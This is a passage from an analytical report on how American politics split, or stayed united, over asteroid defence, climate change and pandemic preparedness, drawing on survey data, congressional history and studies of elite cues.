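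Some of the competition for money came from scientists, because planetary defence, which is applied work, shares a budget with missions that explore planets out of curiosity. The reports in which planetary scientists set their priorities each decade did not rank it highly until the survey for 2023–2032. The inspectors also cited evidence that scientists did not regard asteroid defence as valuable science, which made it harder for a search telescope to be selected.

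NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones that reflect little sunlight. NASA expects it to find two-thirds of the large hazardous asteroids within five years of operation and 90% within about twelve. NASA estimated that the project would need $174 million for 2023 but asked Congress for only $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million. Funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to as late as June 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

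In 2022 several Republicans on the House science committee wrote to NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, to complain that the agency wasn't doing enough to find dangerous asteroids. Nelson was a Democrat serving under a Democratic president, so the Republicans had a partisan opportunity, and they used it to demand more action, as parties competing over a valence issue usually do.

### An alarm in 2025

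Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered with a telescope in Chile in late 2024, was the most serious test of the warning system. Early observations could not rule out an impact with Earth on 22 December 2032. In January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (European Space Agency, 2026) describes it as briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years.

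By late February, further observations had made the chance of an Earth impact negligible. The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until NASA ruled that out using observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres, well below the size that the 2005 act required NASA to look for.

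The alarm began the month Donald Trump returned to office, when the parties were fighting over much else. At a House hearing that May, the Republican chairman of the science committee, Brian Babin, called protection from asteroids a top priority for NASA. But this is weak evidence that the consensus would survive a real emergency, because the danger disappeared within weeks and nobody had to decide whether to evacuate a city or launch a deflection mission.

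Budgets remained the greater problem. In May 2025 the administration proposed cancelling a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid about 335 metres across that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. The inspectors also warned that funding for planetary defence would fall sharply after 2027, leaving no new missions after NEO Surveyor. But NEO Surveyor, a telescope, was not cancelled. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026) described the upheaval of 2025 as over, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

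### The dispute over weapons

The most serious disagreement about asteroid defence has concerned its links with the military. After the Cold War, scientists from nuclear weapons and missile-defence laboratories joined discussions about asteroids, and some proposed deflecting them with nuclear explosions. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it, so building the technology too early might create a greater danger than it removed. In 2007 Felicity Mellor, a researcher in science communication, argued in "Colliding Worlds" that asteroid scientists had drawn close to defence scientists, and that their stories of impacts helped make weapons in space seem legitimate.

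Official planning still includes the use of nuclear explosions to deflect asteroids. The inspectors list them among the possible methods, and the national strategy gives the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons a role in developing deflection technology. NASA has tested only the method DART used.

People also disagree about who should run asteroid defence. In David's *NASA or the Space Force* (2025), Peter Garretson of the American Foreign Policy Council calls it an obvious military mission and a natural extension of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, replies that people in other countries wouldn't trust the US military's warnings. Governments might have to act four to seven years before a predicted impact, when the chance of a collision could still be only one in 20, so they would need to trust the organisation making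 the estimate.

These disagreements haven't divided the parties, probably because they have stayed among specialists. Sagan and Ostro objected to developing deflection systems early, but not to searching for asteroids. Congress could pay for telescopes and a non-nuclear deflection test without taking a side, and with no asteroid on course for Earth, no president has had to decide whether to use a nuclear device. Voters therefore received few signals about which position belonged to their party.

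Garretson's proposal to make asteroid defence part of Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence programme, could turn it into a partisan issue. If Trump adopted the proposal, Democrats who supported the search for asteroids would have to vote for one of his best-known projects to fund that search, and Lee's work on presidential leadership suggests that many of them would refuse.

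## Alliances, defeats and organised opposition: climate change

Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing one family of chemicals, and searching for asteroids means paying for a few telescopes. Limiting climate change means replacing most of the coal, oil and gas that people burn, which threatens some of the country's largest companies and many of their workers. Even so, almost a decade after warming became national news in 1988, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans believed it had begun. The parties divided during a series of political fights, and researchers disagree about whether those fights had to split the country by party.

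### When the parties separated

In most years since the 1970s, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap sorted the answers from 1974 to 2012 by party. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, part of a 2024 AI Impacts report by Jeffrey Heninger, reviews their results. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade.

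The gap between the parties soon reopened. *Political Polarization and the "Green Scare"*, from the Baltimore public radio station WYPR, reports that about 75% of each party said "too little" in 1990. By 1994 only 50% of Republicans did, and the figure later fell to 40%, while the Democratic share barely changed. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes, and Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment?* places the sharpest break between the parties' scores in the early 1990s.

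Voters' answers may have shifted partly because of who was president. The survey asks about current spending, so people can change their answer without changing their view of the environment. Konisky, Milyo and Richardson, in *Environmental Policy Attitudes*, suggest that support peaked in the late 1980s because Reagan had cut back environmental protection. The sociologists Johnson and Schwadel analysed the same survey. In Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, Johnson says that presidential politics drives the divide, and that the divide was about as wide at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency in 1980 as when they published their study.

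That last claim is hard to reconcile with a gap of about 10 points in the late 1970s. But the sudden Republican drop fits Johnson's explanation, because Bill Clinton took office in 1993. Some Republicans who wanted more environmental spending under George H. W. Bush may have thought a Democratic president would spend enough or too much.

Democrats and Republicans also diverged in how much they worried about environmental problems, which depends less directly on the current budget than opinions about spending do. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, combined answers to Gallup questions about six environmental problems into a scale of worry from 0 to 18. She estimated that the difference between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex grew from about 1 point in 1990 to 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

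The gap on climate change itself opened later. Gallup has asked two of its questions since 1997, and the table combines figures from Dunlap (2008), in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, Gallup (2021) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

| Share who agree | 1997 | 2008 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have already begun: Democrats | 46% | 76% | 82% | 82% |
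| Effects of global warming have already begun: Republicans | 47% | 41% | 29% | 28% |
| Partisan gap, in points | −1 | 35 | 53 | 54 |
| It will pose a serious threat in my lifetime: Democrats | 36% | 50% | 67% | 68% |
| It will pose a serious threat in my lifetime: Republicans | 21% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| Partisan gap, in points | 15 | 21 | 56 | 56 |

Until 2008 the gap between the parties grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. Republicans changed much less, and more of them saw warming as a serious threat in 2008 than in 1997. Most of the Republican decline came after 2008. The gap on whether warming had begun was 13 points in 2001, 35 in 2008, 37 in 2016 and 53 in 2021. It widened most while Republicans held the White House, so the split was probably not only a Republican reaction to Democratic presidents.

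Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that the partisan gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey on the cause of warming since 2016. The gap grows with education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 90% of Democrats and about 20% of Republicans say humans are the main cause, a gap of about 70 points, compared with a little over 40 among those who didn't go beyond high school. This resembles Zaller's finding that well-informed partisans divide the most. About four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

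Democrats and Republicans differ even on whether they have experienced climate change. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), eight in ten Democrats said they had personally felt its effects, compared with a third of Republicans.

### Early alliances and the energy tax

Republican leaders did not start out opposed to climate policy. According to Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* (AI Impacts), the Reagan administration was the main architect of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate science. The administration also cut a new climate research centre. Al Gore, then a House Democrat who had studied under the climate scientist Roger Revelle, led hearings against the cuts and won a partial reversal.

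In the summer of 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming had begun. Many climate scientists thought he had gone beyond the evidence. Environmental groups, which had taken only occasional interest in warming, made it one of their main causes, partly because cutting carbon dioxide also served their older aims of cleaner air, energy conservation and protecting forests. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that conserving energy would be the right policy even if the theory of global warming proved wrong. Anyone who disliked those older aims could take his remark as evidence that the science was a pretext.

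In 1989, some members of George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty, and their opposition set off an argument in the news about whether warming was happening at all (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000, *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*). But in 1992 Bush supported the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no binding limits on emissions. The Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

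That year Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won the endorsement of the Sierra Club and other environmental groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics. Once in office, he proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, although these produce hardly any carbon dioxide. It was very unpopular, and each exemption that officials granted to win over an industry encouraged others to ask for one. The administration finally settled for a small tax on gasoline.

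Supporting the BTU tax, which never became law, hurt members of Congress in the 1994 midterm elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Heninger points out that a ban on assault weapons and Newt Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign also contributed to the result. Still, the election gave Republicans evidence that opposing a climate-related policy could win votes.

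### Companies, think tanks and sceptics

Chemical companies had stopped resisting the ozone treaty partly because they could sell substitutes for CFCs, but coal and oil companies had no comparable product. In 1989 fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. This was counter-mobilisation, in which those who would bear the cost of a policy organise to defeat it or cast doubt on the reasons for it.

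Companies could also draw on the conservative movement's research institutes. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap 2003), the most detailed study of these institutes, examined 14 think tanks and found 224 documents on global warming that they had published or circulated between 1990 and 1997. The documents claimed that the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, that warming would do more good than harm, and that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. The first two claims concern warming itself and the third concerns the remedies, so readers who rejected one could still accept another.

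McCright and Dunlap also studied five scientists known for disputing mainstream climate research. Four were fellows of at least one conservative think tank, and the group had ties to the fossil-fuel industry. One of these think tanks, the Marshall Institute, already had scientists who had played down ozone depletion.

The Republican victory in 1994 gave the sceptics a more prominent platform. Fellows of three think tanks testified three times at congressional hearings on warming from 1990 to 1994 and six times from 1995 to 1997. These numbers are small, as 37 hearings in those years included 287 testimonies. But Republican chairmen could now decide which witnesses appeared together. In November 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, who had led the hearing on ozone two months earlier, invited witnesses with opposing views on warming and said that his subcommittee had a duty to present balanced panels.

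AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995) describes a congressional subcommittee hearing at which none of the seven witnesses denied that the climate would change. They disagreed about how much it would change, how harmful that would be and what to do about it. Thomas Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thought warming would benefit humanity, while Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee, said prevention was far cheaper than dealing with the damage. The parties' disagreement in 1995 was therefore mainly over the size of the risk and the remedy, and outright disbelief became common among Republicans only later.

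McCright and Dunlap conclude that the conservative movement was a major reason why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the campaign existed. In July 1997 the Senate had unanimously passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which rejected any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. Neither condition was about the science, and every Democrat who voted supported the resolution. The treaty would probably have failed even without the think tanks.

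The campaign better explains why Republican politicians came to dispute the science, but it is unclear whether think tanks influenced politicians or the reverse. The Marshall Institute published its first sceptical work in 1991, but Heninger finds that most conservative think tanks took no public position until about 1996, well after Republicans had turned against the BTU tax. Think tanks may have supplied arguments to politicians who already wanted them. McCright and Dunlap collected their documents from the organisations' websites, which may hold fewer papers from the early 1990s, so their method may explain part of the apparent surge before Kyoto.

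### The Kyoto campaign

In the autumn of 1997 the Clinton administration tried to persuade the public to support a climate treaty. The campaign began with a televised White House conference on 6 October and continued until the Kyoto talks that December. Krosnick and colleagues surveyed 688 adults just before the conference and put the same questions to a new sample of 725 between late December and February.

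The campaign reached people but hardly changed the overall balance of opinion. From July–September to October–December, newspaper stories on global warming rose from 214 to 519, and television stories rose from 12 to 224. People reported thinking more about the subject and became surer of their opinions, and the share who called it extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%. The share who thought the world had probably been warming was 77% before the campaign and 79% afterwards.

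Strong Democrats and strong Republicans, however, had moved apart:

| Share who agree | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% to 87% | 68% to 69% | 5 to 18 points |
| Warming will happen in the future | 75% to 77% | 66% to 55% | 9 to 22 points |
| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88% to 94% | 84% to 80% | 4 to 14 points |
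| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% to 84% | 67% to 70% | 7 to 14 points |

Krosnick and colleagues think people followed the politicians they trusted. Clinton and Gore were urging action while many prominent Republicans voiced doubts. The news favoured the administration. In the last three months of 1997, 79% of television stories included a claim that warming was real and only 8% included outright doubt. Strong Republicans still became less likely to expect future warming, as research on out-party cues would predict. If people had responded only to the volume of arguments, both parties should have moved towards Clinton's position.

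The estimates of these shifts are imprecise because each sample included relatively few strong partisans. If there were about 120 in each group, the 13-point increase in the first gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because all four gaps grew, although Krosnick and colleagues chose these questions as examples. The surveys also can't separate the effect of Clinton's campaign from that of the advertising against the treaty, since both ran at the same time.

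Which voters moved most is less clear. Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an earlier account by the same researchers, reports that the partisan gap over whether warming was happening grew from 1 to 20 points among people who said they knew little or nothing about it, but only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. By contrast, Guber found in Gallup's 2010 data that Democrats who said they understood global warming were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so were less worried than other Republicans. Perhaps the 1997 campaign was prominent enough to reach people who had never heard where the parties stood, whereas by 2010 the best-informed voters had received years of partisan messages. But the 1997 groups were very small, so the pattern may not be real.

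### From Kyoto to cap-and-trade

Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would not meet its targets. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded the same year, and some of its members accepted that warming was a problem. Newspapers also gave less space to sceptics after 2003 or 2004. Yet the gap between the parties nearly tripled between 2001 and 2008, which suggests that industry lobbying and even-handed news coverage were not all that kept them apart.

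By then the parties' supporters were getting different signals from their leaders. Gore, the Democratic presidential nominee in 2000, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Overall opinion did not shift, but Heninger says that more Democrats became activists and Republicans grew more sceptical. Merkley and Stecula's work on messages from party leaders supports the idea that Democratic advocacy pushed Republicans away. Guber says only that it is tempting to think Gore and other campaigners emboldened the opposition. She shows that worry about air and water pollution fell alongside worry about warming between 2007 and 2010. This suggests that the recession or some other general cause also contributed, since a film about climate change wouldn't make people worry less about dirty rivers.

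Many prominent Republicans still wanted action. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo to help candidates reassure voters that they cared about the environment, presumably because voters expected them to. John McCain co-sponsored a Senate bill for a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor of California, introduced a similar system there. When McCain became the party's presidential nominee in 2008, Dunlap wondered whether he would influence ordinary Republicans. Any influence he had didn't last, since the share of Republicans who saw warming as a serious threat fell from 29% that year to 11% in 2021.

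The best chance for a national cap-and-trade law came in 2009, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey, many because of labour unions or carbon-dependent industries in their districts, and it passed only with some Republican votes. In the Senate, negotiators spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans, and the bill died in 2010 (Egan and Mullin 2023, *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*).

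That failure changed how both parties approached the issue. Environmental groups put more effort into mobilising people who were already concerned and less into persuading reluctant officeholders. Barack Obama turned to regulations, which Donald Trump largely overturned, and Joe Biden then reversed many of Trump's decisions. Democrats eventually passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 without seeking Republican votes, so they needed every Democratic senator and had to make concessions to Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Each step made sense for people who no longer expected help from the other party, but it left Republican voters with even fewer leaders of their own who supported climate policy.

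### Places that depend on carbon

Egan and Mullin give material reasons for Republican resistance to cutting emissions. Many Republican voters work in carbon-intensive industries or live in places that rely on them, so politicians who resist cuts are partly defending their voters' livelihoods. The remedies also require taxes and regulation, which have long divided Americans ideologically. Fossil-fuel companies and the conservative movement used both the economic interests and the ideological divide to build opposition to climate policy.

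Geography matters once a policy threatens places that depend on oil and coal, as the BTU tax and Waxman-Markey did. It doesn't explain the timing alone, because those places also existed in the 1980s, when the parties' voters were moving closer together on the environment. In 2009 carbon-dependent places still had enough Democrats in Congress to endanger a Democratic bill. Since then Democrats have lost many of those seats and won districts full of educated professionals, whose jobs depend less on fossil fuels. This sorting made each party more united. Members of both parties once regularly voted against their own side on climate, and Egan and Mullin find that they now almost never do. Part of today's match between party and carbon dependence is therefore a result of the partisan split, not its original cause.

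Clean energy should in theory pull some Republicans the other way, because local companies and workers now have reasons to lobby them for renewable energy, as oil workers do for oil. Four solidly Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, had 38% of the country's working clean-power capacity in 2021. Texas added more than two and a half times as much that year as California, which added the second most. Yet several Republican state governments have passed laws meant to slow the growth of renewable energy, and leading Republicans have blamed it for power grid failures. Economic interests may take longer to change a party's position than they took to help create it.

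Adapting to a warmer climate divides people less than cutting emissions, and politicians can support it without discussing the cause of the warming. Republican counties face a higher risk of severe floods and fires, so their voters have much to gain from protection. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, committed billions of dollars to flood defences and wetlands while blocking policies to cut emissions and avoiding the words "climate change".

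### Did it have to happen?

Heninger argues that the split was contingent, meaning that different decisions by a fairly small number of people could have prevented it. The Republican Party had favoured small government since 1980, but Republicans supported the ozone treaty and the 1992 climate convention, and turned against environmental causes only in the 1990s. The party's principles hadn't changed much, so he doesn't think they can explain its reversal.

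Heninger attributes the partisan split over climate change to two alliances. In the 1980s environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats in Congress, above all Gore, and made no serious attempt to find an equally prominent Republican. From about 1990 fossil-fuel companies allied with sceptical scientists and conservative think tanks. Most of those think tanks remained neutral for several years, so Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over. Democrats then proposed the BTU tax and signed a treaty on terms the Senate had already rejected, which made it easy for Republicans to campaign against them. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, his summary of the argument, he adds that the split neither increased public support for environmentalism nor made it more effective politically.

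There is little evidence about the environmental movement's own choices. Most of Heninger's examples are decisions by Gore and Clinton, politicians with their own reasons for acting. The movement's clearest act was endorsing Clinton in 1992. Heninger doesn't identify a leading Republican or a conservative think tank that offered to work with environmentalists and was refused. Environmentalists also couldn't create a Republican equivalent of Gore by themselves. If Gore's prominence was so important, it is unclear why his hearings against Reagan's cuts in the early 1980s didn't divide the parties.

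Much of Heninger's argument also works by elimination. He finds that broad explanations such as ideology don't fit the timing or the differences between countries, and concludes that individual choices must be responsible. This is persuasive only if he has considered every serious alternative and each is false on its own. But several causes could have combined. Small-government ideology might have had little effect on environmental policy until someone proposed a large energy tax, and a wider conservative distrust of universities could have added to the effect.

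The most important alternative explanation is a clash between environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies. Both sides were powerful enough to find allies in government, but they had little reason to fight until somebody proposed a policy that would seriously hurt the companies, as happened with the BTU tax in 1993 and Kyoto in 1997. This explains the timing even if environmentalists made no mistakes. It also casts doubt on Heninger's view that these policies were flawed choices, because a better-designed policy that cut emissions as much would have threatened the same companies. Clinton and Gore might have accepted a high risk of defeat because they thought the alternative was no action by either party.

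Even if the clash was unavoidable, it did not have to follow party lines. Fossil-fuel companies had not strongly favoured Republicans before the 1990s, and in 2009 coal and union interests still had considerable influence among Democrats. Each side had allies in both parties, so Congress might have divided by region, as it often has over energy. Heninger's explanation is strongest on why the conflict became partisan, and his evidence is weaker for the claim that environmentalists could have prevented it.

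Dunlap attributes the Republican shift of the early 1990s to a "green scare", in which conservatives came to treat environmentalism as a new threat after the Soviet Union collapsed. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told WYPR that she doubts this and sees the shift as part of a general political polarisation. General polarisation probably did widen the partisan gap on climate change, but when Guber compared nearly a dozen national problems in 2010, Democrats and Republicans differed most in how much they worried about global warming.

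### What other countries can show

Heninger uses a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies to test whether climate policy inevitably divides left from right. Respondents said how much they would change the way they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. The left and right did not differ significantly in seven places: Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as any other.

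General hostility between parties doesn't explain the difference. People in France and South Korea report about as much partisan conflict as Americans do, but AI Impacts finds almost no division over the environment there. Across the 14 countries with data on both, reported partisan conflict and division over the environment were not correlated.

A longer set of surveys complicates this picture. *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries*, by Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, uses surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. For each country and year, it measures how much of the variation in people's answers depended on which party they supported. This method works with any number of parties and doesn't require placing them on a left-right scale.

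Party support became a better predictor of concern about climate change in 14 of the 36 countries, including Britain, France and Spain, which were among the seven that appeared undivided in Pew's survey. It did not clearly do so in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and the study did not cover Singapore. The results can differ because Pew asked people about changing their own lives and grouped them by ideology, while Caldwell and colleagues looked at how dangerous people thought climate change was and which party they supported. A country can also become more divided and still have a small gap.

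The kind of division also differs by region. In the United States and other English-speaking countries, it is mostly between supporters of the main parties, over how dangerous climate change is. In Western Europe it is more about whether people will accept higher prices, taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment, and much of it comes from supporters of green and right-wing populist parties. A European government can therefore lose votes over the cost of climate policy even when the largest parties agree that the danger is real.

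The steepest increases were in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The first two are large fossil-fuel producers, which supports the idea of a clash with industry. New Zealand isn't, so fossil-fuel interests can't be the whole explanation. Caldwell and colleagues also tested whether the parties had separated on climate because voters had divided over the free market. Economic views accounted for much of the change in the United States, but not in most other countries.

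These comparisons weaken any claim that concern about climate change must belong to one party, but they don't show that the United States could have avoided the split. No other country in the surveys combines two main parties, powerful fossil-fuel companies and a Senate in which a minority can block treaties. Pew also conducted its survey in 2021, nearly three decades after the BTU tax, so the results show where each country ended up but not which decisions led there. Pew asked ordinary people about their own willingness to change, which provides little evidence of how their politicians would have voted on an energy tax.

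## When a crisis makes a quiet programme visible: pandemic preparedness

The parties divided over COVID-19 within weeks, much faster than over climate change, where the split developed over many years of political fights. Until then, they had agreed on pandemic preparedness in Congress for about fifteen years. They disagreed at first mostly about lockdowns, masks and the president's conduct. The disagreement then spread, unevenly, to vaccines, international cooperation and the preparedness programme itself.

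### Fifteen years of agreement

In November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza, after a rise in human cases of H5N1 bird flu. Congress was already working on a law. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described its history to a House subcommittee in *Preparing for and Responding to Future Public Health Security Threats* (Inglesby, 2023). He said the anthrax letters of 2001 had drawn attention to biological weapons, and Hurricane Katrina had shown in 2005 that nobody was clearly in charge of the medical response to a disaster. Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, and Ted Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee that drafted the bill.

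Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in December 2006. It put the federal health department in charge of the medical response to emergencies and created a senior post to lead that response. It also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies pay for the late stages of developing vaccines and drugs, when many promising products lose funding. Other parts of the Act support state health departments, hospitals and disease surveillance.

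Congress renewed the Act in 2013 and 2019, with sponsors from both parties each time. *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, links the 2013 changes to the H1N1 swine flu, which mainly affected children, and the 2019 changes to Ebola and Zika. Three times in a row, legislators responded to a health crisis by strengthening the law, so such crises don't automatically divide the parties in Congress.

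Few voters followed any of this, and the programme, like the search for asteroids, had more political support than funding. The 2019 renewal expanded an emergency fund that officials could use before formally declaring an emergency, but as of May 2023 Congress had never put any money in it.

Voters did divide by party over particular outbreaks. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) cites research from Barack Obama's presidency showing that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get the swine flu vaccine, especially if they paid close attention to right-wing media. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites a finding that the politicisation of Ebola made conservatives more hostile to immigrants.

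In 2020, under a Republican president, Democrats were the more worried party. A fixed difference in how much each party fears disease can't explain this reversal. People seem to have been readier to fear an outbreak, or refuse a vaccine, when the other party was in charge of the response. But swine flu and Ebola required little of most Americans, and Congress renewed the Act despite both disagreements.

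### What changed in 2020

A stockpile or a research contract costs each voter a small sum in taxes. But in the spring of 2020, before there was a vaccine, the response to COVID-19 was for nearly everyone to change how they lived, and most states ordered residents to stay at home. The restrictions affected people unevenly. An office worker with a laptop could keep earning a salary while a waiter or a shop owner lost income, and places with few early cases closed along with places that had many. A presidential election was due in November, so opinions about the disease were also opinions about how well Donald Trump was handling it.

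The burden of stay-at-home orders can't have started the division, because politicians were already talking differently about the pandemic before the first order. In a 2020 article, Jon Green and colleagues studied tweets about the pandemic that members of Congress sent between 17 January and 31 March. They trained a computer program to guess an author's party from a tweet's text and date, and it was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the parties peaked in mid-February, about a month before the first state told its residents to stay at home. Democrats stressed the threat to public health, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses.

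This measures how easily a computer program can tell the parties apart, not how much they disagreed. A Republican who criticised China and a Democrat who asked for more tests might have supported the same measures. At that stage the pattern resembled ordinary party competition, in which each side talks about the part of a problem that suits it. Voters who followed their leaders, as Zaller's model predicts attentive voters will, would still have heard two different accounts of the danger.

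Gadarian and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults from 20 to 23 March, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. The table shows the share who had taken each step and the partisan gap after adjusting for age, income, education, state and other characteristics.

| Step taken in response to COVID-19 | All adults | Democrats minus Republicans, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for information about it | 55% | 19 |
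| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 |
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 9 |
| Bought hand sanitiser | 41% | 8 |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 |
| Visited a doctor | 5% | about 0 |

These gaps are modest beside the 54-point gap on the cause of warming, and most people in both parties were washing their hands more and avoiding crowds. The gaps are also based on self-reports, and some people may have answered as they thought a good Democrat or Republican should. Still, when the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of 38 behaviours, worries and policy views, party was already selected more often than any other characteristic they measured. Differences in the news people followed and in the number of local deaths didn't account for the gaps.

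On 25 March, two days after the survey closed, the Senate passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. Issue evolution theory predicts that politicians will divide on roll calls years before their voters notice. Here voters had already divided on what to do in their own lives while senators were voting unanimously. The voters were presumably responding to what leaders said on television and online.

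Canadians faced the same virus as Americans and broadly similar restrictions, but their politicians didn't divide along party lines. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined tweets by members of the Canadian parliament from January to 28 March 2020. Of 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19, none from the three main national parties described concern about the virus as overblown, and all three parties urged distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. The study covers only the opening weeks, but it suggests that burdensome restrictions needn't split parties at once, and that American leaders had some choice about whether theirs did.

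### The "liberate" tweets

On 17 April 2020 Trump posted three messages on Twitter, where he had more than 80 million followers, calling on them to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors and stay-at-home orders. The day before, his administration had promised to let governors decide how to reopen. Because he named only three states, Dickson and Hobolt could treat the messages as something close to an experiment in *Elite Cues and Noncompliance* (2024).

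The study used mobile phone location data from Meta, Facebook's owner, to measure how far people in each county travelled and how many stayed in one place all day. It compared the change in the three named states with that in other states that were also under stay-at-home orders throughout. If, hypothetically, movement rose by 5 points in the named states and 3 points elsewhere, the method would attribute the extra 2 points to the messages, assuming that movement would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

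Movement rose about 2 points more in the three states' Republican-majority counties than in Republican-majority counties elsewhere, and the share of people staying put fell about 1 point more. Movement climbed for four days, peaked on 21 April and was level with other Republican counties a day later. Democratic-majority counties didn't clearly change. Arrests of white Americans for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism also rose in the three states, but only the rise on 19 April is clearly distinguishable from chance. Arrests of non-white Americans did not rise similarly. Arrest records don't list party, so the researchers used non-white Americans as a rough stand-in for people less likely to support Trump.

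Dickson and Hobolt tested whether Trump had picked states where people were about to rebel anyway. Cases, deaths, protests, arrests and movement in the previous week did not predict which states he would name. They also tested 49 other occasions that month when Trump mentioned a state on Twitter, and the results were roughly what chance would produce. Protests in the three states increased on 22 April, after the effect on movement had passed.

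Dickson and Hobolt fairly call the effects relatively small and short-lived. But people in every state saw the messages, so the design could detect only the extra effect of being named. If Republicans in Ohio also went out more, that would not show up in the comparison, and the researchers found signs that the gap closed because movement rose elsewhere, not because it fell in the named states. Three messages are also a tiny part of what a president says in a year. *Mobility and Elite Cues* (2020), an early version of another county-level study, found that people in places that voted for Trump in 2016 were less likely to stay at home than people in places that voted for Hillary Clinton, and that behaviour in Republican-leaning counties shifted with his statements about how serious the virus was.

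Most experiments on elite cues record what people tell a researcher, whereas the tweets are some of the best evidence that a cue can change what people do, even at some risk to their health.

### Party or president?

Republicans in 2020 might have been following their party, their conservative principles or Trump himself, and these usually go together. In *Trump Support Explains COVID-19 Health Behaviors in the United States*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2024) tried to separate them by interviewing the same people six times between March 2020 and March 2021. They recorded nine behaviours, including wearing a mask, along with each person's party, ideology and intended vote in the 2020 election.

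Partisan differences in behaviour grew quickly in the early months. But once the researchers controlled for ideology and intended vote, Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to report any of the nine behaviours. Ideology mattered a little. For example, liberals were more likely than conservatives to avoid gatherings. Whether someone planned to vote for Trump or the Democratic candidate mattered far more.

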